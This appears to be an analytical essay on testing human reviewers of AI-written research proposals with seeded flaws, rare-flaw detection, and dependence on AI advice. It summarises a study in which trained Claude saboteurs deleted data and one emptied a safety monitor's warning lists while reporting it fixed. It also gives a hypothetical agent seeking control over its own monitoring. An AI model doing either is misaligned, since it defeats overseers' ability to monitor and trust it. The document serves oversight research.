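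The sample is tiny. Two of the three boards stopped the seed, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 21 to 94 percent, and the boards were not chosen at random. The test also had no sound plan for comparison, so it can't by itself rule out that the third board rejects nearly everything. The boards' reasons are much more informative than the count. The first board's meeting record shows that it relied on a claim it could have checked in minutes, and the other boards' questions show that they had read the plan closely enough to see what was missing.

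None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or the licence. A score that counts only whether a board stopped the plan would be perfect for the second and third boards, even though each missed a flaw that might have mattered a great deal if the rest of the plan had been sound.

Another part of the investigation helps explain why a false clearance might work. The GAO also applied to the Department of Health and Human Services for an assurance, a declaration that a research organisation will follow federal ethics rules. The department approved the application and listed the fictitious company in its online directory. Its three employees handling such applications processed around 300 of them a month, along with 300 board registrations, and did not check whether the information was true. Representatives of one of the boards that rejected the plan later said the assurance number on the company's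 website had made it more credible, so reviewers had treated a nominal approval from an earlier stage as evidence.

AI-written proposals could contain similar claims, for instance that another agent has tested the code or that a data committee has agreed to the use of patient records. A false claim like this would make a good seed, provided the reviewer can check it. Asking for more paperwork, one of the defences that worked against the GAO, may work less well against an AI proposer. The GAO's investigators gave up because inventing the missing documents would have taken them too long, but an agent can write twenty pages of plausible animal data in minutes. The request would stop an agent only if someone then checked the documents it sent.

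### Saboteurs among clean controls

A recent test at Anthropic did include clean controls, although it planted flawed AI models rather than flawed proposals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions were benign. An automated auditor put the models through staged tasks and produced about 2,100 transcripts. In one, a saboteur assigned to repair a crashing safety monitor instead emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed.

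Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He put the probability above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for both benign models. Flipping a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the rates are very uncertain. Three hits out of three are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 44 percent, and zero false alarms out of two are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 66 percent.

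The choice of controls greatly affected how easy the saboteurs were to detect. The controls were benign models that had also been through special training, and they misbehaved more often than Anthropic's public models, in scattered and erratic ways. On the automated scores, only one of the three saboteurs stood out from the benign models, though all three would have stood out from a public model. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts that had scored highest for worrying behaviour. A control that is cleaner than anything in the real queue therefore makes the test too easy. Anyone who plants a flaw by editing a proposal by hand should also make a few harmless edits to the control.

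These saboteurs did not try to hide, and Bowman knew he was taking part in a test. Treutlein and colleagues expect models to be much harder to catch when they do slightly worse work in ways that look like honest mistakes. A subtly flawed research plan is closer to that case. In tests from 2026, such as *Coding With "Enemy"*, people overseeing AI coding agents often missed planted sabotage.

### Seeds that are easier or odder than real flaws

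Test designers invent the flaws they plant, so these can differ from the flaws that proposal writers habitually introduce. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers would not normally see papers as poor as the ones in their test. A high detection rate for unusually bad planted flaws, such as the swapped datasets that Ho and colleagues used, is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch flaws in ordinary work.

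The parts of a seed that contain no flaw also affect how reviewers judge it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a report, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and gave higher marks for method to the version with a positive result, although the methods were identical. Reviewers may also be more lenient with proposals that promise exciting results. If the agents that write an organisation's real proposals tend to promise a lot, the seeds have to promise as much, or reviewers will read them more critically.

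To make planted flaws more realistic, an organisation can take flaws that ruined its earlier projects, or that deep audits found in approved plans, and put them into sound proposals. It can also test reviewers on documents that already contain flaws. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* used the reporting problems already present in 119 manuscripts to compare the usual review process with early-career reviewers who had completed a training module and used an online checklist. Both approaches leave out flaws that everyone misses, so even a hit rate on natural flaws is probably too high.

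For this reason, seeded scores are more trustworthy for comparisons than as absolute figures. If two reviewers with similar false-alarm rates see the same seeds, and one stops 70 percent of them while the other stops 30 percent, the reviewers probably do differ, even if neither score matches that reviewer's hit rate on ordinary proposals.

### When flaws are rare

A test in which half the proposals are flawed also differs from ordinary work in how common flaws are, and people can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching displays for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

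*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one (a shift in criterion), but their ability to tell targets from other things (sensitivity) did not reliably change. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average is probably somewhat inflated.

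A shift of this kind could make a seeded score badly misleading. Suppose half the proposals in a test are flawed, and a reviewer stops 70 percent of the flawed ones and 5 percent of the sound ones. If 1 percent of proposals are flawed in ordinary work, and the reviewer's criterion shifts by the amount needed to explain the 2005 result, the hit rate there would fall to about 33 percent and the false-alarm rate to about 0.5 percent. Because d′ is the same in both settings, it describes this reviewer better than the hit rate does, but no one could tell from d′ alone that two thirds of the flawed proposals are getting through.

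Rarity may not make reviewers of proposals more lenient, however, and the experiment with the most similar materials found the opposite. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, had people judge research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. The team wrote hundreds of mock proposals, and independent raters confirmed that they ranged from ethical to unethical, according to Scientific American. As the researchers gradually made the unethical proposals rarer, participants began to call innocuous studies unethical, Daniel Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette (2018).

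Feedback may explain the difference. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people who learned after each decision whether they had been right became slower to report rare targets. People who got no feedback did not, and in some sorting tasks they shifted the other way. Reviewers of research proposals seldom find out whether a decision was right, and certainly not within seconds. On this evidence, rare flaws might lead to more false alarms rather than more misses. But Levari and colleagues' participants were not deciding about real research. A psychologist also reports on FORRT, a site for research on replication, that a student failed to replicate the first experiment in the series, which used coloured dots, with online participants. An organisation can't assume the effect goes in either direction, and should look at its own controls.

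The obvious remedy is to keep seeds rare. In the earlier example of 2,000 proposals a year, 5 percent of them flawed, adding 40 seeds and 40 controls raises the share of flawed proposals to only 6.7 percent, which reviewers would hardly notice. But with seeds making up about one proposal in fifty, someone who reviews 200 proposals a year would see only four seeds a year, and would need ten years to reach the 40 required for even a rough estimate of their hit rate. Pooling a team's results would be quicker but could hide one careless reviewer.

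Seeds can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to look for a T or an O among similar letters, with each appearing in 10 percent of ordinary trials. They then mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target. When all the extra targets were Ts, people got better at finding Ts in the ordinary trials, but not Os. Eye tracking in a related experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at the shapes that resembled the more common kind of extra target.

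Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners immediately when they have caught one. By analogy, reviewers who repeatedly see planted false citations will probably check citations more often but may be no better at noticing an impossible budget. Their score on planted flaws would then rise much faster than the rate at which they catch real ones. To detect this, an organisation can reserve one or two kinds of flaw for occasional use and see whether reviewers catch those as often as the familiar kinds.

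The improvement is still worth having. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried for missed rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. False alarms stayed very low in Becker and colleagues' experiments, but telling a T from an L is much easier than telling a sound plan from a flawed one.

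### Reviewers who know, or guess

Some of the *BMJ* reviewers searched the literature and discovered that their test papers were altered versions of published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some then assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that somebody had inserted errors and looked harder for them. Recognising a test can therefore either lower or raise a reviewer's score.

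Knowing in general that a test is under way seems to matter less. Godlee's trial included one group of reviewers who received the altered paper in the journal's usual way and did not know they were in a study. The groups did not differ significantly in how many weaknesses they noticed. In another trial of journal reviewers, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans saw no apparent Hawthorne effect, which is a change in people's behaviour caused by knowing they are being studied. But these reviewers' jobs were not at stake. Awareness of a test could have a much stronger effect on reviewers whose contract or reputation depends on the score.

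The greater danger is that reviewers will recognise a particular seed as a test, and clean controls can be used to check for this. After each batch, reviewers guess which proposals were tests. Correct guesses about seeds prove little, because reviewers may simply have noticed the planted flaw, as the organisation wants them to. Controls have no planted flaw, so if reviewers distinguish them from real proposals more often than chance would predict, something else must be revealing the test material, perhaps the file name, the length or the time of day it arrives.

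Reviewers also talk to one another. If an organisation sends the same seed to ten people over two months and the last five catch it far more often than the first five, the earlier reviewers have probably told the later ones about it. Using each seed only once avoids this but takes a lot of work, because experts must check every new seed. The problem is worst in small teams. In a group of four who share an office, a seed can probably be used only once, and the person who writes the seeds may be a colleague whose style everybody knows.

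Managers can leak a test too, and may have more reason to. If an outside body judges a laboratory by its score on seeded tests, the head of the laboratory benefits from warning reviewers that a test is coming. Outsiders should therefore control both the timing of the test and the list of seeds.

### Software that catches the seed first

Many organisations will have an AI system screen proposals before anyone reads them. Suppose one of them submits 100 seeded flawed proposals, the system removes 80, and the human reviewer stops 5 of the remaining 20. The organisation can truthfully report that its process stops 85 percent of flawed proposals, but the reviewer's own hit rate is 25 percent, with an interval of about 11 to 47 percent because the reviewer saw only 20 seeds.

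Reporting the two stages separately solves most of this problem when the software removes proposals outright. The problem is harder to solve when the software only adds a warning and leaves the decision to the person, because a reviewer who rejects everything with a warning and approves everything without one will have exactly the same score as the software. One way to detect this is to hide the warnings from reviewers on a random half of the seeds and controls. If a reviewer catches far fewer seeds without the warnings, the reviewer was relying on the software. This is only safe for test material that the organisation can withdraw, because hiding warnings on real proposals could let a dangerous one through.

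Treutlein and colleagues measured the human contribution more directly, by comparing how many saboteurs the automated auditor found alone (one) and with a person (three). The auditor had correctly flagged sabotage in many individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. A person who read only the summary would have added very little in this case.

An organisation can also choose seeds that its screening software misses, so that every one reaches a person. These will be harder than average, or at least harder for software, and the organisation will need a new set after each software update. Even then, nobody can be sure who found the flaw, because a reviewer may paste the proposal into a chatbot and copy out its objections. Unless the organisation records or forbids this, a reviewer may score well only because they have access to a good model. That is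 fine if the organisation only wants to stop flawed proposals, but not if it wants a check that is independent of AI.

### Low scores that come from lack of skill

A reviewer who misses a seeded error may still have made an effort. In the *BMJ* data, trained reviewers spent about 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers about 109, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, but they still missed most of the errors. Schroter and colleagues (2008) warn editors in particular about errors that concern the context of a study. Reading the text more carefully might not help much with these errors, because a reviewer has to know something about the field that the text doesn't mention.

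In other tasks, attention does seem to be the main problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often people's minds wandered as they searched for rare or common targets, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Visual search is more repetitive than reading research plans, at least for the first few plans of the day, but reading the sixtieth AI-written proposal of the week may be more like screening baggage than reviewing for a journal.

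A short follow-up can help to separate the two causes. After the reviewer has decided, the organisation points to the passage with the flaw and asks whether anything is wrong with it. Suppose a reviewer stopped 30 percent of the seeds and recognises the flaw in 40 percent when shown the passages. More careful reading could then raise the hit rate to about 40 percent at most, and the organisation needs a different reviewer or a second one with other expertise. If they recognise 90 percent instead, the flaws were within their competence, and the organisation should look at workload or at whether reviewers feel free to refuse.

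Anyone shown a passage in the follow-up and asked what is wrong with it will suspect something, so the organisation should point to some sound passages too and count how often the reviewer objects to those. The follow-up will also tend to overestimate competence, because a flaw that is obvious in one highlighted sentence may be hard to recognise when the evidence is spread over thirty pages.

### Deceiving the reviewers

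A seeded test deliberately wastes reviewers' time and lets them believe the work is real, and they may reasonably object to both. The *BMJ* reviewers were unpaid, and those who completed all three test papers spent several hours on manuscripts that nobody intended to publish. Seeded tests can also damage trust. Reviewers who suspect that any proposal could be a test may become harsher towards genuine ones, which would show up as false alarms. This would harm human researchers who submit proposals alongside the agents and have not agreed to the test.

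Schroter and colleagues avoided most of the deception by asking for consent, telling reviewers that the papers were part of the study and getting approval from a university ethics committee. This made their sample selective, since only 609 of the 1,256 reviewers they assessed were eligible and agreed to take part. Godlee left one group unaware. The GAO did not ask for consent or warn the boards. To limit the harm, it withdrew its plan from the two boards that had objected, and Kutz refers to all three boards only by number.

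The usual reply to the objection is to ask reviewers for general consent in advance. When they take up the role, they agree that a small share of what they see will be test material, without knowing which proposals or when. They have then accepted being misled within known limits. The *BMJ* and Godlee results give some reason to hope that such a notice wouldn't change behaviour much, and the airport system shows that people can work under one for years.

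This reply is weaker when consent is a condition of employment, because a reviewer who needs the job can't easily refuse. The organisation can make the arrangement fairer by counting test proposals as ordinary paid work, telling reviewers beforehand how the scores will be used, and letting them argue that a seed was not seriously flawed, since they will sometimes be right. Dismissing somebody over a handful of missed seeds would be unjust on statistical grounds alone, because the intervals are so wide.

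Reviewers should also learn which proposals were tests. Telling them at once is more open and lets them learn from a miss, but it also teaches them what seeds look like. In the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, the rarity effect was larger when feedback came after every trial. Feedback in batches showed no reliable effect, although that finding rests on a single publication. A monthly debriefing would be a sensible compromise for most organisations.

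General consent can't replace a test like the GAO's. If investigators suspect that a whole board approves whatever it receives, asking the board for permission gives it time to prepare. The case for deceiving people without their consent is strongest when an outside body with legal authority is testing an institution on behalf of the people that institution is supposed to protect. That justification doesn't extend to an employer that wants to know whether its staff are reading carefully, because it can ask for their consent first.

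## Testing whether reviewers notice proposals that serve the wrong aim

A misaligned proposal serves an aim that the approving body does not hold, though it may be technically sound. Planting one is harder than planting a technical error. A reviewer can find a missing control group by reading the plan, but can recognise a wrong aim only by comparing the plan with something outside it, such as what the organisation wants to learn, what else it could do with the money, or what it has already approved that year. So a specialist who checks every method thoroughly could still approve every misaligned proposal.

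### A reassuring study, a useful permission and ten good projects

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its new model deceives people. An agent proposes to ask the model 500 factual questions, such as the capital of Peru, and count the false answers. The sample is large, the scoring is reliable, and the agent claims only to measure how truthfully the model answers factual questions. But a model that deceives people only when deception helps it finish a task would do as well on this test as an honest one. The results couldn't reveal such a model, yet they may reassure the company enough that it cancels a better test. A reviewer could catch this problem by asking what a deceptive model's results would look like.

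Suppose an agent proposes to cut a laboratory's electricity bill by moving computing jobs to nighttime. It openly states in the plan that it would need permission to pause or cancel any team's jobs. The plan would save money, but those jobs include the software that monitors the laboratory's agents, and the laboratory forbids AI systems to control their own monitoring. Reviewers who think of the plan as an energy project will probably approve it.

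A batch of proposals can also serve the wrong aim even if each proposal in it is good. For example, a foundation that funds malaria research might promise to spend 30 percent of its budget on drug resistance. An AI system then sends it ten good proposals, five on vaccines and five on mosquito control. Neither topic is a fair reason to reject a proposal, but approving all ten leaves no money for drug resistance. The omission could be chance, since ten proposals drawn at random in the planned proportions would all miss drug resistance about 3 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰).

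### Seeds that breach a written priority

Before an organisation can plant test proposals that serve the wrong aim, it needs a written statement of its priorities that is specific enough for a proposal to clearly violate. For example, people can usually agree on whether a plan gives an AI system control over its own monitoring, but they are likely to disagree about whether it "supports safe AI".

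The organisation should settle the statement before anyone discusses it with the AI system that writes the proposals, because such conversations can change people's priorities. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans played a mayor dividing spare funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They then revised their budgets after discussing them with a chatbot, which in some groups had a hidden political slant. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points. Participants who noticed the slant were no less affected. These were quick decisions about an imaginary city, and a board's long-held priorities may be firmer. But if the board's priorities shift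 towards what the AI favours, the AI's proposals will no longer conflict with them.

Experts then read each candidate seed separately and say which priority, if any, it breaches. The organisation might keep a seed only if at least four out of five experts name the same priority without a hint. Baig and colleagues found that experts agree poorly about general quality, so the question has to be this narrow.

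The choice of experts matters too. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that institutions and the communities affected by research should have authority over its goals, and researchers over its hypotheses, methods and interpretation, though they admit that the boundary is blurred. On this view, a panel of only malaria scientists could judge whether a trial would work, but it would need other members to judge whether the trial served the foundation's purpose.

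Controls and scoring work as they do for technical seeds. The control for the electricity project would not give the agent access to the monitoring software. A reviewer who sends the seed back only because the savings look too high has not noticed that access. Nobody seems to have published a hit rate for seeds of this kind.

The malaria example needs a different procedure, because no single proposal in it is a seed. The organisation can give some reviewers a batch that omits a priority and others a batch that covers every priority, then count how many in each group say something is missing. Reviewers who see only one proposal at a time can't pass this test, so somebody else has to look at the whole batch.

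### Switching the AI's recommendation

AI systems often rank proposals as well as write them. If people approve whatever the system ranks first, it effectively sets the direction of research, even though a person signs every approval. Heidari and Mohseni point out that no one can tell whether a person "chose" a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first. That is true of a single decision, but an experiment can measure how much the ranking affects approvals over many decisions.

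The organisation takes a set of test proposals and randomly decides, for each reviewer and proposal, whether the AI appears to recommend approval or advise against it. The text of the proposal stays the same, and nobody sees the same proposal twice. The result is a simple difference:

dependence = approval rate when the AI recommends − approval rate when the AI advises against

A reviewer who always follows the AI scores 100 percentage points, and one whose decisions it does not affect scores 0. The following made-up example has 400 decisions, a quarter of them on misaligned seeds.

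| | Approved when the AI recommends | Approved when it advises against | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals | 126 of 150 (84%) | 93 of 150 (62%) | 22 points |
| Misaligned seeds | 35 of 50 (70%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50 points |
| All | 161 of 200 (80.5%) | 103 of 200 (51.5%) | 29 points |

For approval rates p₁ and p₂, each based on n decisions, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly:

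(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

This gives 20 to 38 points for all proposals and 33 to 67 for the seeds. The true uncertainty is larger if only a few reviewers made all the decisions.

The row for the seeds is the most worrying. These reviewers stop 80 percent of misaligned proposals when the AI advises against them, but only 30 percent when it recommends them. An AI system that proposes something will usually also recommend it, so 30 percent is the better estimate of how many the reviewers would stop in practice.

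Some dependence is reasonable if the advice is good. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI scores for research proposals with those of a human panel. The best model's agreement with the panel was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its scores were on average 0.48 points from the panel's mean, compared with 0.57 for human reviewers. So a reviewer could reasonably give the model's opinion some weight, at least on general quality. The same may not hold for whether a proposal breaches a stated priority, and on that question the organisation already knows the right answer for each seed.

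A low dependence score doesn't prove that review is substantive. A reviewer who approves everything has a dependence of 0, as does one who tosses a coin, so the measure must be reported with the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Reviewers who know about the test can also game it by ignoring the AI until the test is over. And if the switched advice is absurd, reviewers will stop trusting it, and the test will underestimate how much they normally follow the AI.

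Giving reviewers false advice about real proposals could get bad projects funded. For live decisions, it is safer to hide the AI's real advice at random, as with the software warnings, while still showing any warning of danger. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) provides a statistical framework for randomly hiding advice. This design measures how much the advice changes decisions, but not what reviewers would do if the AI began to recommend the wrong things.

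### How far people follow the advice

The clearest experiment that switches what the AI recommends comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five job candidates. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two not. In the most extreme conditions for high-status jobs, people favoured the white candidates about 90 percent of the time when the AI recommended only them, and 9 percent of the time when it recommended only the others. Switching the recommendation therefore changed the rate by about 81 points. With no AI, the rate was 49 percent. People who called the recommendations poor were often still swayed by them.

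But these people lost nothing by following the AI, because the candidates were equally good and not all of them could be chosen. They were also online volunteers with four minutes per decision. Reviewers who choose between a good proposal and a bad one should depend on the AI much less. They may depend on it nearly as much when they choose between two good proposals with different aims, and those are the choices that set the direction of research.

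*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect in an experiment with real ideas. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, and had 228 screeners (72 experts and 156 students) decide which of 48 entries to a health competition should go forward. GPT-4 judged every entry, and screeners saw its verdict alone, its verdict with written reasons, or no AI input.

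| | Passed when the AI said pass | Passed when the AI said fail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice hidden | 78% | 62% | 16 points |
| Verdict only | 88% | 40% | 48 points |
| Verdict with reasons | 88% | 35% | 53 points |

The top row shows a gap of 16 points even when screeners couldn't see the AI's advice, because people and the AI partly agreed about which entries were good. Seeing the verdict added about 32 points to that gap, and seeing both the verdict and the reasons added about 37. Without the top row, the full gap of about 50 points could be taken for dependence on the AI. An organisation that only compares its reviewers' past decisions with the AI's past advice has no such baseline, so it will count independent agreement with the AI as dependence on it.

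The AI's written reasons mattered most when it failed an entry on criteria that MIT Solve considers subjective, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time. Screeners passed 76 percent of these entries without AI advice, 56 percent when they saw the AI's verdict, and about 45 percent when they also saw its reasons. The reasons made no difference on objective criteria. These included whether an entry addressed the challenge question, which is the criterion closest to a judgement about aims, so it isn't clear that written reasons would make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong aim.

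A later account, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners given either kind of advice chose better than those given none. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), only the bare verdicts improved decisions. Both report that adding reasons made screeners follow the advice more often but did not improve their choices. The 2025 account also found some evidence that the reasons led screeners to reject more unconventional entries with high potential. An organisation that asks its AI to explain its rankings so that reviewers will be more critical may well make them less critical.

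Experts reviewing for real grants are also open to influence, though less so. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues had medical researchers score proposals on an eight- or nine-point scale, then showed most of them invented scores attributed to other reviewers and let them revise. Final scores were about 1.2 points lower after low invented scores than after high ones. The few reviewers who saw no other scores all kept their original ones. The invented scores supposedly came from colleagues rather than an AI, and everyone had already committed to a score, which probably limited the effect.

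Those reviewers' comments show the risk of relying on written reasons. One reviewer had given a proposal 5, saw scores of 1 to 3, and lowered the score to 3, justifying the change with a detailed criticism of how the study would handle a confounding factor. The criticism may have been right, but the reviewer lowered the score only after seeing numbers that had nothing to do with the proposal. Reasons like this show that somebody read the plan, but not that its content alone determined the decision.

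### Comparing a year's approvals with the priorities

An AI system can also steer research through what it proposes. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, when asked for advice, language models repeatedly rank AI-related options first. Someone who asks once which field to work in and is told "AI" has little reason to object. Reviewers see one answer at a time, so they would miss a bias that is visible only across many.

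A portfolio check looks for this kind of pattern. At the start of the year the organisation writes down what share of its approvals or budget each priority should get. At the end, people who don't know which proposals came from an AI sort them by topic. They should sort the submissions as well as the approvals. If the malaria foundation received 200 proposals and approved 40, the result might look like this:

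| | Planned share | Submitted | Approved | Share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug resistance | 30% | 20 | 4 | 10% |
| Vaccines | 40% | 100 | 20 | 50% |
| Mosquito control | 30% | 80 | 16 | 40% |

The misallocated share of the portfolio is half the sum of the absolute differences between planned and actual shares, which here is (20 + 10 + 10) / 2, or 20 percent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if each approval had a 30 percent chance of being about drug resistance, the probability of four or fewer out of 40 would be about 1 in 400.

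The reviewers didn't cause this gap, because they approved 20 percent of the proposals on every topic. The proposers submitted hardly any work on drug resistance, so telling reviewers to be more careful wouldn't help. If 60 of the 200 submissions had been about drug resistance and the reviewers had still approved only four, they would have approved 7 percent of those and 26 percent of the rest. The foundation would then need to ask them why. They might have a good reason, such as the drug-resistance proposals being weak.

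Topic labels are easy to manipulate, since an agent can add a sentence about drug resistance to a vaccine proposal. Labelling proposals by what the money will pay for makes this harder. Labellers may also change their standards from year to year. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) dealt with a similar problem by having researchers rate the same idea again in each round of a survey. An organisation could slip a few of last year's proposals into each new batch.

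### Drift in US grant proposals

The best evidence that research can change direction without any single bad decision comes from US public funding. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the journal *PNAS*, examined about 5,700 proposals, including rejected ones, that two universities had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It also examined all the awards the two agencies made public for 2021 to 2025, about 131,000 in total.

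They estimated how much of each abstract an AI had written or altered by comparing its vocabulary with that of abstracts from before ChatGPT and of AI rewrites of those abstracts. To measure distinctiveness, they converted each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated its average distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year:

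distinctiveness = average of (1 − cos θ) over last year's awards

Here θ is the angle between the two embeddings, so abstracts with similar meanings have a distance near 0. Finally, they ranked the abstracts within each year.

Proposals with more AI involvement were less distinctive in all four datasets. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement was associated with a fall in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. These comparisons were between proposals by the same investigator, so the pattern doesn't just reflect heavier AI use by more conventional scientists. Smoother prose doesn't seem to explain it either, because abstracts from 2021 were about as distinctive after an AI rewrote them as before. The same increase in AI involvement was also associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but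 with no significant difference at the NSF.

These decisions may all have been correct. A reviewer who prefers the clearer and more feasible of two plans is doing the job properly, but thousands of such choices can still leave a funder with fewer unusual projects. In *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), Qian told Kellogg Insight that AI may help an individual scientist win funding while scientists' ideas as a whole become more alike.

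The study doesn't show that AI caused the convergence, since investigators may turn to AI more often for proposals that were already conventional. It also isn't evidence of intent, because the pattern could arise without any person or AI system wanting a narrower range of research. And because the study ranks abstracts within each year, a shift in the whole portfolio can only be inferred from comparisons between proposals.

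The study doesn't measure the quality of review either. Nobody re-examined the proposals to see which deserved funding, so the NIH's reviewers may have favoured AI-assisted plans because they were better, or because they looked more like earlier successes. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian said he could only speculate about the reason. A proposal's distance from last year's awards is also different from its distance from an agency's priorities. For example, a funder that wants steady progress on one disease might welcome proposals that resemble its earlier awards.

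An organisation can still use the measure to check its own portfolio. If the foundation funded the right number of vaccine projects but they all tested nearly the same vaccine, average distances between proposals would reveal the problem even though the topic shares looked perfect.

### Who decides that an aim is wrong

A serious objection is that a "wrong aim", unlike a missing control group, is a matter of opinion. A reviewer might approve a vaccine proposal over one on drug resistance because she thinks the foundation's priorities are out of date. The test would count this as a miss, although she may have thought harder about the foundation's purpose than anyone who followed those priorities. A laboratory that promotes reviewers with high scores could therefore select for conformity.

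Heidari and Mohseni give the objection some support. They argue that decisions about research priorities get their authority from deliberation among people, and that values are not fixed facts to be discovered. They compare this to an election, which citizens would still need to hold even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty. By the same reasoning, a statement of priorities that a director wrote alone has little authority, and a reviewer's failure to enforce it is not serious.

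The usual reply is that the organisation can measure how much the people who set the priorities disagree, and report it with the results. Suppose five of them judge every seed, and reviewers stop 18 of the 20 seeds that all five consider a breach but only 9 of the 20 on which the five split three to two. A single hit rate of 68 percent would hide the fact that reviewers catch most clear breaches and are about as divided as the priority-setters on the rest. If the priority-setters split on most candidate seeds, the organisation needs to rewrite its statement of priorities before testing reviewers against it.

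This reply works well against vague priorities, but not against a panel whose members all think alike. Five setters from the same department may all agree on something that patients, or the public who pay for the research, would reject. Reporting who the setters were and including people from outside would help.

The danger of conformity is easier to deal with, because the organisation can score whether reviewers notice that a project falls outside its priorities separately from whether they reject it. A reviewer who points out the mismatch but argues for funding the project anyway has given the approving body a chance to disagree. The hit rate counts this decision as an approval, just as it would if the reviewer hadn't mentioned the priorities, but only an approval that doesn't mention them suggests that the reviewer never considered what the project was for.

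## Rejection and modification rates

Most organisations already know how often their reviewers reject proposals or ask for changes, because both figures are easy to collect from the record of decisions. A low rejection rate cannot show whether a board or court is a rubber stamp unless we also know how many of the proposals were flawed, though critics often cite it as proof.

In the earlier example of 2,000 proposals, reviewers A and B each stop 165, or 8.25 percent. A catches 70 percent of the flawed proposals, while B, who picks at random, catches about 8 percent. The share that a reviewer stops depends on three quantities:

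stop rate = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

A's stop rate is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.25 percent. B's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 8.25 percent, so its stop rate would be 8.25 percent at any base rate. An organisation that knows only the stop rate can't work out the base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate, because it has one equation with three unknowns.

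A very high approval rate can also come from an excellent reviewer. If 1 percent of proposals are flawed, a reviewer who catches every flaw and never raises a false alarm approves 99 percent.

The stop rate becomes more useful once the organisation has an independent estimate of the base rate, for instance from deep audits. A reviewer can't have caught more flawed proposals than they stopped, so:

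hit rate ≤ stop rate / base rate

If 5 percent of proposals are flawed and a reviewer stops 1 percent of all proposals, the reviewer catches at most 20 percent of the flawed ones, even if every stop was correct. The base rate of flawed proposals also affects how suspicious a long run of approvals is. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of flawed proposals and never raises a false alarm has about a one in four chance of approving 200 proposals in a row if 1 percent are flawed, but less than a one in a thousand chance if 5 percent are.

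### A court that approved 99.97 percent

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews federal agencies' requests for intelligence surveillance. It works in secret and normally hears only from the government. In the *Stanford Law Review* essay *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, Clarke reports that agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and the judges denied 11. Critics in Congress and the press took this 99.97 percent approval rate as evidence that the court was failing.

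Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge, answered with a different figure in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, reporting that 24.4 percent of the matters submitted from July to September that year had ended in substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. The changes affected either the information the government provided or the powers it received. Corrections of typing errors were not counted. Walton admitted that it could be a judgement call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

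An earlier letter, which he enclosed, explains why the approval rate does not reflect these changes. The government normally sends a draft at least a week before it wants a decision. A staff lawyer looks for weaknesses, the judge forms a preliminary view, and the lawyer tells the government what it is. The government can then add facts, accept a shorter authorisation, ask for a hearing or drop the request. The statistics sent to Congress covered only final applications, so they left out every request that the government dropped after learning that the judge would refuse it.

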